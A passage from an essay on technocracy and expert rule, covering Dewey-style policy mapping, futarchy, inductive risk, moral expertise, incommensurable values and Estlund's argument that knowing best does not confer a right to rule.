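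Dewey thought that people can revise their goals as well as their means in all practical inquiry. *Cartography of pathways* (Edenhofer and Kowarsch, 2015) sets out his pattern of inquiry in five steps. People notice a problem, analyse it and say what they want, think of means, examine what those means would lead to, and look at what happened when they tried them. They may revise both the goal and the means in the fourth step, and again in the fifth.

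Their example is a government that wants to keep global warming below 2°C as cheaply as possible. It taxes carbon and subsidises renewable energy, and a large share of the new energy comes from crops. Growing so many crops for fuel may raise food prices and cause farmers to clear land, which releases greenhouse gases. The government now has to add food security to its goals, and it may end up reconsidering the 2°C limit itself. If it had asked its experts only for the cheapest way to meet the target, it might not have learned of the problem until food prices rose.

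Hanson replies that voters can always change the measure, and he adds a safeguard for mistakes that people discover late. In a second market, traders would bet on welfare as the legislature will define it a year from now. If they expect representatives to realise that the current definition leaves out food prices and to correct it, their bets can block the crop subsidy before it becomes law.

The safeguard relies on voters finding out that they care about something the measure leaves out. The price in a futarchy market is a single number. A voter might learn from it that the subsidy would raise measured welfare by 0.02, but not that food would cost more and energy less, which she would need to know to change her mind. Hanson could add separate markets for food prices and for anything else people might care about. But voters would then use forecasts to decide on their goals, as Dewey recommended,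 and the vote on values would no longer come first.

Tyler Cowen, Hanson's colleague at George Mason, said in 2007 that he didn't think values and beliefs could be so easily separated. Hanson replied that he had never said it was easy. Cowen's doubt applies even to Hanson's simplest measure, GDP. Most people who want a high GDP want it because they believe that people in rich countries live longer and happier lives, rather than for its own sake. Hanson himself defends GDP by saying that rich countries seem better off. A representative who votes to put GDP into the measure is therefore voting on a belief about means. To avoid this, representatives would have to include only things that people value for their own sake, such as happiness and freedom, and these tend to be the hardest to measure.

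Cowen also thought that bad government is too complex a problem for prediction markets to solve. Hanson replied in *Cowen Disses Futarchy* that one could say the same of elections, judges and constitutions, which are all simpler than the problems they deal with. That seems fair. The difficulty of separating values from beliefs is a more serious objection to futarchy, since the whole design depends on separating them.

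### How much evidence is enough

Even experts with a precise goal have to decide when they have enough evidence to report a finding. In 1953 the American philosopher Richard Rudner argued that they can't do this without making value judgements. No amount of evidence makes a scientific claim certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of making such a mistake inductive risk.

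Suppose that allowing a harmful food additive would be 99 times as bad as banning a harmless one. A regulator who wants to minimise the expected damage should then ban the additive if the chance that it is harmful is above 1 per cent. If allowing a harmful additive is only 9 times as bad, the threshold is 10 per cent. Now suppose the chance, given the evidence, is 4 per cent. A toxicologist who reports that the additive is "safe" has chosen a threshold above 4 per cent, and so has judged how much worse one mistake is than the other, though she may think she has only described her results.

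Richard Jeffrey, another American philosopher, replied in 1956 that the scientist should report the 4 per cent without calling the vaccine "safe", and leave the minister to apply the threshold the government has chosen. Jeffrey added that a scientist can't know every use people will make of her findings. A batch of vaccine may be safe enough for animals but not for children, so no single threshold could be right for every use. Rudner had anticipated this reply. He objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 4 per cent has to accept that the figure is correct, and that claim might also be wrong.

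Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, has shown that the problem arises well before the final report. She cites research on whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer in rats. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver at different times disagreed about how many showed malignant tumours. Calling the borderline cases malignant makes it more likely that a government will regulate a harmless dose, while calling them benign makes it more likely that people will get cancer. These decisions affect the data before anyone calculates a probability. Douglas thinks that values can help to decide how much evidence is enough but must never replace evidence.

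The German philosopher Gregor Betz defends the value-free ideal against this argument by saying that scientists can hedge their claims until no reasonable person would doubt them. To use invented numbers, the pathologists could report that between 10 and 18 rats out of 50 had tumours, depending on how one classes the borderline slides, and leave the rest to the politicians. This often works, and it is better than a confident figure that hides how cautious somebody was. But if the government would ban dioxin at 18 and allow it at 10, it can't decide from the range alone. A study also involves dozens of such choices, and somebody has to decide which are important enough to mention.

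Jeffrey and Betz preserve much of the division of labour, but they give more of the work to politicians. Under their proposals, a minister who would once have been told that an additive was safe has to think about thresholds and borderline slides.

Hicks thinks the value-free ideal fails in practice more because qualified scientists can dispute almost any finding than because of inductive risk, since agencies have managed to act as if all the consequences of error were the politicians' business. Competent scientists can nearly always make a respectable case for a different method, more data or another explanation, so a company or campaign group that dislikes a finding can usually find a qualified expert to dispute it and accuse the other side of bias. People then fight over the science because they disagree about the policy, which damages the scientific authority that was supposed to keep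 the two apart.

### Experts who draw maps

Edenhofer and Kowarsch try to repair the division by giving up the claim that experts can leave values out. They think facts and values are always entangled, and that words such as "efficiency", "risk" and "development" bring value judgements into reports that look purely technical. They ask experts to work out several complete policy paths and to state the value assumptions behind each. Each path includes goals, means, side effects and uncertainties.

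In their model, researchers first define the problem together with the people it affects. They explore the possible paths and publish the results. The public debates the paths and politicians choose among them. Researchers have no special say at this stage. Some years later, researchers look at what the chosen policy did, and that becomes the starting point for the next round.

For the minimum wage, economists might describe one path that raises it by a pound, one that uses taxes to top up low pay and one that changes nothing. For each path, they would say who gains, who loses and how much weight a lost job would need for that path to be the best. An economist who thinks ten raises justify a lost job and one who wants a hundred could agree on this description, just as they could sign the same forecast. But with the description, parliament could look at the paths before deciding how many raises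 justify a lost job.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has worked partly in this way. Its 2014 report on reducing emissions, which Edenhofer helped to lead, compared different levels of ambition without recommending one. Edenhofer and Kowarsch would like future reports to go further and describe what the world would look like with 1.5, 2 or 3.5 degrees of warming. They admit that this would take an enormous amount of work, that there is little research on how existing climate policies have turned out, and that many governments would rather not have theirs evaluated.

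Experts who map the possible policy paths keep some power, because nobody can explore every path. Edenhofer and Kowarsch quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". If economists leave out the tax-funded path, parliament may never think of it. Edenhofer and Kowarsch propose involving politicians and affected groups in the selection, and including paths that reflect opposing political views. This should catch the obvious omissions, but somebody still has to choose which groups to invite.

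A map of policy paths is also less useful than a recommendation to a minister who has to decide soon. Edenhofer and Kowarsch accept this, since they think politicians, not researchers, should negotiate the compromise between competing goals. They call policymakers "navigators" and researchers "mapmakers", whereas Plato made the expert the navigator. Their model avoids the charge of incoherence because experts no longer claim to know which path is best, but for the same reason experts no longer rule. Politicians may still ask them to carry out the chosen path, which is technocracy in its weak form. Someone who wants experts to make the decisions would have to show that experts do know something about priorities.

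## The reply that some priorities are correct and experts can know them

Even if economists disagree about how many raises justify a lost job, some number may still be correct. Geologists disagreed for half a century about whether the continents move, although the question had a correct answer throughout. Anyone who thinks that some number is correct, and that experts can find it, rejects step 3 of the incoherence argument, the claim that technical expertise yields no single answer to a priority question.

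Some answers to priority questions look plainly wrong. If a government put a thousand people out of work so that one man could earn an extra pound a year, almost everyone on the left and the right would call it a mistake rather than a difference of taste. And if some ways of trading jobs against wages are mistakes, then perhaps people who think hard about these trade-offs make fewer mistakes than people who don't, as in most other subjects.

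Because economics doesn't teach how much a lost job matters, technocrats would need moral expertise as well, or the government would have to find other people who have it.

### Singer's case for moral experts

For much of the twentieth century, leading British philosophers denied that they had any moral expertise. C. D. Broad wrote in 1940 that moral philosophers have no special information about right and wrong, and A. J. Ayer wrote in 1949 that people who look to them for guidance are making a mistake. Peter Singer answered them in *Moral Experts* (1972). He imagined that a wealthy man had overpaid him, and that he had to choose between telling the man and giving the money to famine relief. Singer argued that anyone who cares about honesty can be honest, but caring doesn't settle a conflict between honesty and charity. He added that settling it takes thought, which some people do better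 than others.

Singer's longer example is whether to eat meat. To decide, one needs to know how much animals can suffer, how farmers rear and slaughter them, how a vegetarian diet affects health and whether the world would have more food without meat. One then has to pick out the facts that matter, combine them with a moral view and make sure that a liking for meat hasn't affected the result. Singer concluded that someone who knows moral concepts and arguments well and has plenty of time will probably reach a sound conclusion more often than someone with neither advantage.

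Training of this kind could help in setting the minimum wage. An economist might assume that enough raises justify a lost job and ask only how many are needed. A philosopher would probably ask whether small gains to many people can ever outweigh a serious loss to one. If they can, giving a penny a year to enough people would justify ruining somebody, a difficulty that a minister might never think of.

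Even so, a diligent civil servant also has time and information. In *How moral philosophers can help society*, Mintz-Woo (2025) doubts that having more time is a mark of expertise, because an expert chess player needs less of it than a novice. That leaves skill with moral arguments, and it isn't obvious that this skill leads people to true conclusions.

Singer's own work is a good test of what the skill can do. In the Oxford lecture *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, Singer (2015) described much of it as an attempt to show people that their moral beliefs are inconsistent. Most of us think it would be seriously wrong to let a small child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes. Yet most of us don't condemn people who fail to save children in poor countries at a comparable cost. Singer admits that anyone who argues this way only offers a choice. A reader could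 also make her beliefs consistent by deciding that it is fine to let the child drown.

Hardly anyone will decide that, so the example is effective. With priority questions, people can often give up either belief easily. Suppose a minister counts a pound as three times as important to a poor family as to a rich one when she sets taxes, but counts all pounds equally when she plans roads. A philosopher can show her that the two policies conflict, but she can remove the conflict by changing either one.

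### Brennan and the test for voters

Jason Brennan, who defends epistocracy, makes moral judgement a qualification for power. According to van der Haak's *The Incompatibility of Moral Relativism and Brennan's Argument for Epistocracy*, Brennan thinks it unjust for an incompetent or morally unreasonable body to make decisions that greatly affect people's lives and impose them by force. Brennan doesn't say exactly what moral reasonableness requires, but wants it "filled in by the truth, whatever that is".

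That is a fair statement of principle, but a government that wants to exclude unreasonable voters needs a test, and somebody has to write down the right answers. Brennan has suggested letting the public decide what goes on the test. Van der Haak objects that if everybody has an equal say in choosing its values, the public is already deciding the aims of government, and the system is a kind of democracy.

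Brennan has a stronger argument against Thomas Christiano, a philosopher who thinks citizens should choose society's aims and leave the means to legislators. Brennan replies that voters need some social science even to choose between aims such as economic growth and protecting the environment. A voter who wrongly believes growth always ruins the countryside may rank growth low for that reason alone. So people who know more may well choose better aims. But social science can't resolve a disagreement between two people who agree on everything a new motorway would do and still disagree about building it.

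### What realism, relativism and expressivism imply

Moral realism, as the philosopher Prabhpal Singh defines it, holds that moral statements can be true or false, that some are true, and that their truth doesn't depend on anybody's attitudes. If realists are right, there may be a correct answer to how many raises are worth one lost job. But a government can't use an answer that nobody knows, so realism supports technocracy only if somebody knows the correct priorities and other people can recognise that she does.

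Most people are also reluctant to defer to anyone on moral questions. It is sensible to take a pill because a doctor said to, but someone who believes that eating meat is wrong only because a philosopher said so, and can't say why, seems to have missed something. McGrath (2011), in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, thinks that realists have trouble explaining such doubts, because if there are moral facts, we would expect some people to know more of them than others, as with medical facts. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers an explanation that compares moral deference to deferring to someone who is no more likely to be right than we are. If that is the reason, we should become more willing to defer to someone who turns out to be more reliable.

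Moral relativists think that moral claims are true only relative to something, such as the values of a society. In the version Van der Haak uses, the majority's values determine what is right. If most people in Britain think that thirty raises justify a lost job, then thirty is the correct number in Britain, and a pollster is better placed to find it than a philosopher. Van der Haak cites research suggesting that moral philosophers' values differ systematically from those of their society, and concludes that a relativist should prefer democracy to epistocracy. His conclusion follows fairly easily from this kind of relativism, but the relativism is hard to accept because it implies that anyone who opposed slavery when most people supported it was wrong.

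Expressivists such as Ayer think moral claims express attitudes and don't state facts. On this view, someone who says jobs matter more than wages isn't reporting a fact, and there is no correct weighting for an expert to discover. It doesn't follow that all attitudes are equally good, and Singer points out that even Charles Stevenson, one of the best-known expressivists, wasn't committed to that. For instance, a person's attitude may depend on a factual mistake or conflict with her other attitudes.

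Experts can also serve attitudes that people share. Bertrand Russell, who held a view much like Ayer's, allowed that once people accept an end, such as the greatest happiness, they can investigate scientifically whether capital punishment promotes it. Nearly everyone wants fewer children to die of measles, and a health agency can work towards that without knowing whether "children's deaths are bad" states a fact. So the weak form of technocracy doesn't need moral facts, as long as people agree about what they want. But priority questions usually concern things they disagree about.

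### Why nobody can score moral experts

Even if some priorities are correct and some people know them, a government still has to find those people. When the experts are forecasters, it can tell the good from the bad by checking their predictions. An economist who predicts that 20,000 people will lose their jobs turns out to be right or wrong within a few years, and after a hundred such forecasts it is fairly clear how good she is. The psychologist Philip Tetlock scored experts in this way, and Holst (2023), in *Worries About Philosopher Experts*, cites his work as evidence that many of them forecast disturbingly badly.

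No event could show that thirty was the right number of raises. If the minimum wage goes up, we will find out how many people lost their jobs, but not whether the raises were worth those losses. Two groups of philosophers might disagree about the number, and one group might be more reliable, but Mintz-Woo, following the philosopher Michael Cholbi, says there is no generally reliable way to tell which.

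Qualifications don't solve this problem, because a degree in moral philosophy is good evidence that someone can argue about priorities but much weaker evidence that she has the right ones. Singer explains that when philosophers mark student essays, they judge the quality of the argument and ignore whether they agree with the conclusion. Two students can therefore get top marks for defending opposite answers.

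A person can have a sort of moral track record. In 1958 Broad signed a letter to *The Times* calling for the repeal of the law that made homosexual acts a crime. Most people in Britain would now say he was right. A government could look for people who were early to support several such changes and ask them about the next one. But we can judge their records only by our present values, so we would mark down an expert for recognizing a moral mistake that most of us still make.

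### When equally good judges disagree

The American philosopher David Christensen imagines two friends who split a restaurant bill equally and work out the shares in their heads. They are equally good at arithmetic and have looked at the same bill, but one gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident in their answer. This is the conciliatory view of disagreement between peers, who are people equally well informed and equally good at judging.

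Suppose two philosophers have read the same forecasts and the same arguments, but one thinks ten raises justify a lost job while the other wants a hundred. If the conciliatory view is right, neither can claim to know the right number, even if one of them happens to have it. Mintz-Woo notes that moral philosophers do disagree widely, although they have access to the same information. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, philosophers split fairly evenly among moral theories that put consequences, duties or character first.

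Defenders of the steadfast view, such as Thomas Kelly, reply that what a person should believe depends on how good the arguments are. Someone who has judged them correctly needn't give up her conclusion just because an equally able person has misjudged them. Adam Elga accepts much of the conciliatory view but argues that it needn't make people give up their positions on abortion. People who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions too, so they have little reason to regard each other as equally reliable on the subject.

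Kelly's and Elga's replies may each allow a moral expert to keep her belief, but they are of little use to a minister. The minister sees two well-qualified, confident philosophers who each think the other is wrong. She could rely on philosophers only where they agree, for instance that slavery is wrong, but in those cases the public usually agrees with them already.

### When neither option is better

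The problem so far has been finding the right ranking, but some pairs of options may not have one. A government might have to choose between licensing a mine that would bring 2,000 jobs to a poor valley and keeping the valley as a nature reserve. If it appoints a panel of excellent moral experts, they might study the question for a year and conclude that neither option is better than the other. That could mean the two are equally good, but it could also mean that there is no right ranking of them.

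The philosopher Ruth Chang calls the argument against that inference the small-improvement argument. Suppose the mining company finds that it will employ 2,001 people instead of 2,000, which makes the mine slightly better. If the original mine had been exactly as good as the reserve, the improved mine would have to be better than the reserve. But it seems absurd that one extra job should make it better. So the original mine was not better than the reserve, nor worse, nor equally good.

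In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) also gives a more abstract version that doesn't require anyone to judge a particular case. A mine with ten jobs would be worse than the reserve, and a mine with 50,000 would be better. Suppose that adding two jobs can never turn the mine from worse to better. Then at some number of jobs in between, the mine must be neither better nor worse. It can't be exactly as good as the reserve at that number, because then one job fewer would make it worse and one job more would make it better, so adding two jobs would turn it from worse to better.

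The obvious objection is that one option is better and the panel has failed to find out which. Chang replies with the case of a university committee comparing two philosophers' writings. Its members read everything, argue about it and take opinions from around the world, and the evidence persuades them that neither candidate has shown more talent, rather than leaving them unsure who has. Her reply is strongest for matters of taste, such as whether coffee or jasmine tea tastes better to you, where you have special authority over the answer. Nobody has that authority over the valley, and the panel may have overlooked something important. But even if it has, an answer that a panel of excellent moral experts couldn't find in a year would not help a government.

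Many people who believe in incomparable options are value pluralists, who think there are several basic values that don't reduce to one. Isaiah Berlin is the best-known example. Someone who thinks only happiness matters can instead try to convert both jobs and wildlife into happiness and compare the totals. Pluralists can still make some comparisons, such as judging the ten-job mine clearly worse than the reserve. Chang thinks even the hard cases are comparable, because two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good.

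If the mine and the reserve are on a par, or can't be compared at all, an expert would have no ranking of them to report. She could still say that both are better than turning the valley into a rubbish dump. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out two standards for a justified choice. One requires the choice to be at least as good as every alternative, so neither option is justified. The other, associated with the economist Amartya Sen, only requires it to be no worse than any alternative, so either will do. Sen's standard seems more sensible for governments, which have to do something with the valley. But the expert's knowledge then can't settle which of the two options to choose, and she has no better claim than the voters to make that choice.

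A moral expert with limited knowledge could still settle some questions. Suppose she knows that inequality aversion should be between 0.5 and 2, and that no number in that range is better than any other. She can't choose between policy G, with incomes of 20 and 100, and policy W, with 30 and 80, because each scores higher in part of that range. But if W's incomes were 40 and 78, it would score higher at every number in the range, and she could recommend it even though total income would be slightly lower than under G.

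Treating either choice as acceptable can also lead to a worse outcome over time. Suppose one government licenses the mine, the next replaces it with a reserve slightly smaller than the original, and a third brings back the mine with 1,900 jobs. Each choice may be defensible by itself, but the valley ends up with a worse mine than the one first licensed. The British philosopher John Broome thinks that someone who has chosen should stick to the decision unless they are prepared to disown it. That is good advice for a person choosing a career, but new governments often disown their predecessors' decisions.

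Broome doubts that incomparability exists. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, he argues that "better than" is vague, much as "bald" is. For some men, it is neither true nor false that they are bald. Likewise, it may be neither true nor false that the mine is better than the reserve. This explanation is attractively simple, since everyone already accepts that words can be vague. However, Broome's main argument for it relies on a controversial principle about comparisons, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several published counterexamples weaken that argument.

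Whether he is right makes little difference for technocracy. Childhood has no sharp end, but the law needs one, so parliaments pick a birthday. A parliament could similarly rule that a mine must bring at least 2,500 jobs to justify the loss of the reserve. Experts might be able to tell it that 50 would be far too few and 40,000 more than enough. But if "better" is vague between those numbers, there is no line for experts to discover, and anyone who draws it at 2,500 is making a decision.

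### Philosophers as advisers

Governments consult philosophers most often about medicine and the life sciences, but Holst notes that philosophers have also advised on defence policy and financial regulation. She worries that philosophers have biases like everyone else, that officials can't easily tell a good philosopher from a bad one, and that people may stop treating a question as political once an ethics expert has pronounced on it. On the other hand, philosophers tend to state their value judgements openly, and citizens can criticise open judgements more easily than those hidden in a cost estimate. Holst thinks that careful design of advisory bodies can reduce the risks.

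Mintz-Woo proposes a more modest job for moral philosophers. He distinguishes strong moral experts, who reliably know which moral position is correct, from weak moral experts, who know the main positions that might be correct and can work out what follows from each. He thinks moral philosophers are generally weak experts. They can tell people what a moral theory would commit them to, and people can then decide whether they are willing to accept it.

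A voter might reject the idea that small gains add up, because it implies that giving enough people a penny each would justify ruining somebody. A philosopher could point out that if small gains never add up, a government should refuse to let one person lose a job even if millions of others would get a raise. Both positions have implications that are hard to accept, and the voter is better off knowing about both before she picks one. Mintz-Woo warns that people who consider a theory in isolation may reject it for a fault that all its rivals share.

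Mintz-Woo contrasts this with a proposal by the political theorist Avner de Shalit, who wants philosophers to talk to ordinary citizens and build their opinions into philosophical theories. A philosopher might, for example, ask bus passengers what they think about immigration. Mintz-Woo objects that she would then decide which of their answers were worth keeping, although she has no better claim than they do to know which values are right. He wants philosophers to do their work first and leave the final judgement to the public. This depends on people wanting to read moral philosophy, and he accepts that many won't. Much of it is also expensive.

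Mintz-Woo volunteered as an expert for an Irish working group on carbon budgets in 2024 and 2025. He thinks a policy commission's only philosopher should act as a "conduit", explaining what different moral theories imply and where they agree. If the commission has several philosophers with different views, each can act as a "partisan" and argue for her own. A government that appointed a partisan as its only philosopher would get a clear recommendation, but it could not tell whether another philosopher would have recommended the opposite.

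Weak moral experts can improve a government's decisions, but they lack the knowledge of priorities that would justify putting them in charge. Strong moral experts would have that knowledge, but it's unclear whether anyone could identify them. Whether the knowledge would give them a right to rule is a separate question.

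## The objection that knowing best gives no right to rule

Suppose that thirty raises is the correct number to demand for each lost job, and that one economist knows this and the answer to every other priority question her government will face. Many people would still object if she imposed those answers on a country that had never asked her to, and their objection couldn't be that she is mistaken.

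The American philosopher David Estlund, in *Making truth safe for democracy*, breaks the case for putting her in charge into three steps:

1. Claims about what a government ought to do are often true or false.
2. A few people know these truths much better than everyone else does.
3. Their knowledge is a strong moral reason for them to hold power.

Opponents of expert rule often deny that there are political truths, or that anyone knows them better than anyone else. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, calls denying political truth "deep and exotic business" and thinks a case against rule by experts shouldn't depend on it. He points out that anyone who thinks sex discrimination is unjust already believes in a political truth. Most of us also think that some people are much worse judges of politics than others. So he accepts that some people know best and asks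 why that should give them power.

### "What makes you boss?"

*About this Issue*, in the online magazine Cato Unbound, collects a 2006 debate between Estlund and the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan opened by claiming that voters make systematic mistakes about economics. He suggested that the American president's Council of Economic Advisers might strike down laws as "uneconomical", much as the Supreme Court strikes down unconstitutional ones, and that graduates might get an extra vote. Estlund replied that a proper exam for rulers would include moral questions, such as when to risk soldiers' lives abroad and how much liberty to give up to protect the traditional family. He doubted that economists would do better than other people on the exam as a whole, and thought his "morally wise mother" might beat them.

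In a post on Cato Unbound, Estlund described what he calls the expert/boss fallacy, which is to reason "I'm right about what the law should be. Therefore I should rule." The argument needs another premise, perhaps that whoever knows best may make laws and force others to obey them. If that were true, Catholics would have a right to rule everyone else as long as Catholic doctrine was correct. Estlund thinks non-Catholics would have a fair objection to Catholic rule even if the doctrine were correct. He says that replacing "Catholics" with "economists" doesn't improve the argument.

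We often let experts decide things for us, but a surgeon's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most people have never consented to their government.

The comparison with religion applies better to an economist's priorities than to her forecasts. When she says that thirty raises justify one lost job, she is much like a bishop, who may be right but whose reasons many sensible people reject.

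Caplan wasn't persuaded. He thought "because I know best" was a much better answer than "because there are more of us" to Estlund's question of what makes someone boss. Estlund agreed that a majority also has to answer that question, so he needed a test that majorities could pass but experts could not.

### What reasonable people could accept

Estlund's test is that a claim to authority must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. He adapts it from the American political philosopher John Rawls, who wrote of "reasonable" citizens. A view can qualify even if it is mistaken, but not just because somebody holds it. In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, Estlund gives the examples of a man who rejects a constitution because it doesn't make him king, or because it gives too much power to the fairies. Under this test, we can ignore him, as well as people who object to political equality because they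 think their own race should rule.

The test depends on what qualified people could accept, not on what they do accept or how many of them there are, so it is not a vote. Estlund even says that economists would have a right to rule, within limits, if their superior wisdom passed the test.

Caplan answered that he found the average American's views on economics "at least moderately crazy and vicious". If he is right, those views don't qualify and economists can ignore them. Much therefore depends on which views qualify, and Estlund gives no general rule for deciding. The philosopher David Enoch complained that Estlund sorts particular views in an ad hoc way. Estlund (2009), in *Reply to Commentators*, answered that people can recognise good and bad examples without a general theory, just as they can recognise that something is good without a theory of goodness. That is a fair answer for the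 fairies example, but it is less helpful with a voter who thinks that a job doesn't count if a foreigner loses it, because some people would call her vicious and others patriotic.

Contested priorities make the test much harder for an expert to pass. A nurse might think the government should accept the loss of a job only in exchange for a hundred raises, because losing a job can wreck a person's life and a raise seldom transforms one. We have assumed that she is wrong, but her view is neither crazy nor vicious, and it gives her a reason to distrust the economist, who seems to her to keep underrating the harm of losing a job. The economist would have to win their argument about priorities before the nurse would consider her wise about them.

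The nurse can accept the economist as an expert on employment and still favor the hundred raises. A claim to know how many jobs a law will eliminate may therefore pass Estlund's test even if a claim to know how many losses are acceptable does not. This leaves room for the weak form of technocracy.

### Biases that come with an education

Estlund used the test against John Stuart Mill's plan to give educated people extra votes. He grants that a well-educated population tends to govern itself more wisely than an uneducated one. But giving educated citizens more votes wouldn't necessarily improve government, because they may differ from everyone else in other ways. States in the American South once used literacy tests that kept poor black citizens from voting. Literacy may well make people better voters, but the tests excluded many of the people who knew most about racial injustice.

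One possible fix is to give the extra votes to a group of educated people who match the population in race, class and sex. Caplan made a similar correction when he compared the opinions of economists with those of other Americans. After he adjusted for race, sex, income and job security, most of the difference remained.

Estlund replies that the corrected group might still contain too many racists, which would be hard to check, or have some fault that nobody has thought of. He imagines that highly educated people are more sexually frustrated than others and therefore govern like puritans. Estlund doesn't require proof that this is true, only that a reasonable person could suspect something like it, since privileged groups have often had biases that their contemporaries missed. In the case of the minimum wage, a reasonable person might suspect that economists with secure university posts don't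 know what it is like to lose a job.

The objection also applies to people whom egalitarians might want to favour. Some argue that victims of injustice should have more influence because they understand justice best. Estlund accepts that his argument blocks this proposal, because a reasonable person could think that injustice also damages its victims' judgement.

### Would democracy pass?

Thomas Mulligan, in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, thinks that Estlund's objection proves too much. He proposes that an objection of this kind is sound only if at least one plausible form of government survives it, and he applies this test to democracy. Large groups may judge better than most of their members would alone, but voters may also have biases that cancel the advantage. Caplan's research suggests that Americans underrate the benefits of markets and of dealing with foreigners,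 and several studies found that racial prejudice reduced Barack Obama's vote in 2008. This is much better evidence of bias than a guess about sexual frustration. A reasonable person could conclude that voters' biases outweigh the benefits of group judgment, in which case democracy would fail the test.

Estlund had already answered a similar objection from the philosopher Yuval Eylon. Majority rule doesn't single out any group as wiser than the rest. If the law gives graduates two votes, everyone else can ask why graduates get the extra vote and they don't, but a voter who loses an ordinary election had the same vote as the people who outvoted her.

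Estlund sets a low standard for democracy: it should do better than chance. If fairness were all that mattered, a country could replace elections with coin flips, which are just as fair and much cheaper. People want elections partly because they expect voters to show some intelligence. Estlund compares an election to a jury trial. A jailer has a duty to hold a prisoner whom a jury has convicted, even if the jury got it wrong, because trials have a decent tendency to reach the right verdict and all qualified people can see this. Similarly, a democratic law can bind someone who correctly believes it is bad.

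Even this standard may be too high. Estlund says he is "not sure" whether reasonable people could doubt that democracy beats random choice. He then relies partly on an improved democracy, in which voters care more about the common good than they do now. Mulligan adds that if all political power needs a justification, the natural starting point is no government, so democracy shouldn't get the benefit of the doubt. He would keep the test but tighten the definition of "reasonable" to exclude worries unsupported by evidence, though he doesn't supply the new definition.

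Mulligan's criticism seriously weakens the argument from hidden biases, since any government might have faults that nobody can name. It weakens the nurse's complaint less. If a majority settles on thirty raises, she has lost a vote, but nobody has told her that other people's judgement about jobs and wages counts for more than hers.

Two recent papers raise the same issue about artificial intelligence. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, ask why an AI that understood human values perfectly shouldn't choose which questions scientists study. They answer that even if an AI could predict an election with certainty, announcing the winner wouldn't replace the election, because the result gets its authority from citizens who deliberate and vote. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, discusses American agencies whose work has become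 too complex for courts, Congress and the public to oversee. He wants AI to reveal the assumptions and trade-offs behind an agency's decisions so that these overseers can challenge them. He treats both competence and democratic control as requirements of modern government, so a more capable agency would still have to answer to the public.

### Whom should the nurse obey?

Viehoff reaches much the same conclusion as Estlund without asking what reasonable people could accept. He thinks an expert has authority over someone only if obeying her makes up for that person's own failings. For example, a man has a heart attack on a plane, and a doctor who can't personally treat him tells another passenger what to do. The passenger ought to help but doesn't know how, so he should follow the doctor's orders.

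The doctor's authority is limited because it depends on the passenger already having a duty to save the man. Governments claim much more authority. They tell parents to send their children to school whether or not the parents think it worthwhile. A ruler whose authority came from expertise would therefore have to be an expert on what people ought to do, as well as on how to do it.

People who obey an expert to avoid their own errors can also err in choosing whom to obey. Suppose the nurse is right about priorities 60 per cent of the time and a true expert is right 90 per cent of the time. If all the false experts are always wrong, the nurse gains by obeying only if she picks the true expert more than two times in three. Viehoff concludes that people usually need to be quite a bit better at spotting the expert than at judging the question. That seems a little too strict, because false experts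 are sometimes right. If they are right 40 per cent of the time, the nurse gains as long as she picks the true expert more than 40 per cent of the time.

The bigger obstacle is that a ruler needs authority over most of the country, so most citizens have to choose the same expert. People who can't make shoes can still tell whether a pair fits, and they can often agree on who is a good shoemaker. But the nurse can judge an adviser's priorities only by her own, and her neighbour, who thinks ten raises make up for one lost job, will judge by his and choose someone else. Each may have good reason to follow the adviser they choose, but no adviser has authority over both of them.

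They might agree if they both obeyed people with some visible mark that happened to go with wisdom, such as a degree from a particular college. Viehoff doubts that this would last. The mark would bring money and respect, so people would acquire it without becoming wise, and citizens who had never known why it mattered wouldn't notice that it no longer went with wisdom.

Viehoff's view still allows governments to appoint experts, because the reason to obey an official can differ from the reason to give her the job. For instance, people may need someone to coordinate them and have a duty to obey whoever holds the office that does this. Competence is then a good reason to choose someone for the office, but her authority comes from holding it, and a less competent rival would have that authority if he got the job.

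Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, argues that Estlund's test doesn't block every form of epistocracy, and offers a simpler reason why greater expertise needn't justify greater power. A government's options may depend on who governs. Suppose that trade unions will cooperate with an elected parliament but not with a panel of economists. The panel can choose between policies worth 50, 60 and 70 points, and picks the one worth 70. Parliament can choose between policies worth 60, 75 and 90, and picks the one worth 75. The country does better under parliament, even though the panel chose the best policy available to it and parliament didn't.

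This argument is modest, and it can also favour experts. If foreign lenders trusted the panel more than they trusted parliament, the panel might have the better list.

### A right to competent government

Jason Brennan, who defends epistocracy, agrees that knowing best doesn't give anyone the right to rule. A nutritionist, for example, may not force people to follow a diet, even if it would be good for them. But Brennan bases epistocracy on a different principle, which Caplan quotes in Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*. It holds that when citizens are ignorant, incompetent or morally unreasonable about politics, this justifies denying them authority over others. Brennan can therefore ask what entitles ignorant voters to rule others, without having to show that expertise entitles anyone to rule.

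Voters' mistakes also harm other people. In Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority* (2006), Caplan says that economists who blocked a tariff would mostly be preventing the majority from bossing consumers around. He asks how much more arrogant it is to boss people around without knowing better, if it is arrogant to do so because one knows better. Estlund accepts that majorities' rights are limited and that they may not, for example, boil anyone in oil. He denies only that they always lose their authority when they are mistaken.

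Brennan also rejects the complaint that ranking people's political judgement insults them. *Judgments of Superiority*, an extract from his book *Against Democracy* published by Bleeding Heart Libertarians, describes a customer choking in a shop where a surgeon is present. A bystander with no medical training says that he and the surgeon are equals and should flip a coin to decide who helps. Brennan thinks the surgeon should take charge and the bystander should get over any insult. He argues that other voters should do the same if better-informed voters would spare the country unjust wars and poverty.

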